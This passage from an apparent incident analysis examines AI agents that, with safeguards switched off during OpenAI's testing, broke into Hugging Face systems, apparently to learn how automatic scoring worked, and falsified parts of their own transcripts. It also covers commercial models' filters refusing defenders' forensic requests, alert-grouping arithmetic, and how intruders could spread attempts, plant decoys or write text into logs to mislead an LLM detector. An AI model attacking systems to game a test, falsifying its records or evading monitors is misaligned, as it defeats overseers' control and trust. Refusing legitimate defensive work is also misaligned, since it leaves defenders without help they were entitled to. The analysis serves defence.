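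Actions alone can also mislead defenders about what an intruder wants. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to contain them. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the automatic scoring worked. A defender who protected only the solutions might have left the agents' real target exposed.

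Such an analysis can take a lot of work even with full cooperation. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits on some 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts weren't fully reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those examined.

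### Why some models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial models that run on their developers' servers. This required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

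A safety filter is also a classifier, and in this case it produced false positives. The text of an attack looks much the same whether an intruder writes it or an investigator asks what it does. The cases differ in who is asking and why, which the filter couldn't detect. A looser filter would have helped Hugging Face but might also have helped an intruder who claimed to be investigating. Checking in advance which customers are security teams would give the filter some of the missing information, although an intruder might steal one of their accounts.

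The safety filters restricted only the defenders. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what its models could do, so the attacking agents ran without the restrictions that paying customers face. Hugging Face doesn't regard this as an argument against safety filters. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, which also keeps stolen credentials and attack data on their own systems.

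OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That may be true, but the claim concerns a known attack by agents that weren't facing those safeguards. Like a detector's score on last year's traffic, it is weak evidence of robustness to adaptive attackers.

### Cheap failures and the traces they leave

Forlini reports from the timeline that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A human intruder loses time and patience at each dead end, but the agents could just try something else. Willison (2026) notes Hugging Face's view that a human could have found and used the same weaknesses, and that the main difference was speed. The company concluded that this speed makes ordinary weaknesses a greater burden for defenders, because attackers can test more paths and replace failed ones faster, while defenders have more evidence to interpret.

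But defenders can also find that evidence. Suppose an intruder makes 1,000 attempts in a day from one machine, and each has a 0.5% chance of success and a separate 1% chance of triggering an alert. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.3%, and the intruder will trigger about ten alerts. If the network also produces 1,000 false alarms a day, an analyst who reads the alerts one by one will find that only about one in a hundred is real.

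Grouping the alerts by machine makes the intruder much easier to detect. If the network has 500 machines and the false alarms fall on them at random, each machine has two a day on average, while the intruder's machine has about twelve alerts. A rule that calls an analyst whenever a machine reaches ten alerts in a day would catch this intruder about three times in four. False alarms alone would trigger the rule only about once every six weeks.

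Real false alarms are less evenly spread. One badly configured backup can cause dozens on the same machine, so the rule would alert the analyst more often than that. The intruder can also spread the attempts over 100 machines, which adds only 0.1 alerts to each machine's daily total. Spreading them over 100 days has the same effect but, unlike using more machines, gives up the advantage of speed. Hugging Face's intruders worked from many short-lived environments and communicated through public services that many ordinary programs use, so a rule based on where the traffic came from would have had trouble connecting their actions.

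A language model can look for less obvious connections, such as the same credential appearing in two unrelated places. It is also another learned agent that an opponent can study. Much of the data it reads records the intruder's actions, so the intruder has some control over what it sees. Intruders could produce decoy alerts to use up the defenders' attention, or write text into the logs that encourages the model to treat an attack as routine. Hugging Face mentions decoys in its disclosure, but doesn't report whether the intruding agents had learned what its detector would notice, or whether anyone has since tested the detector against an intruder with that knowledge.
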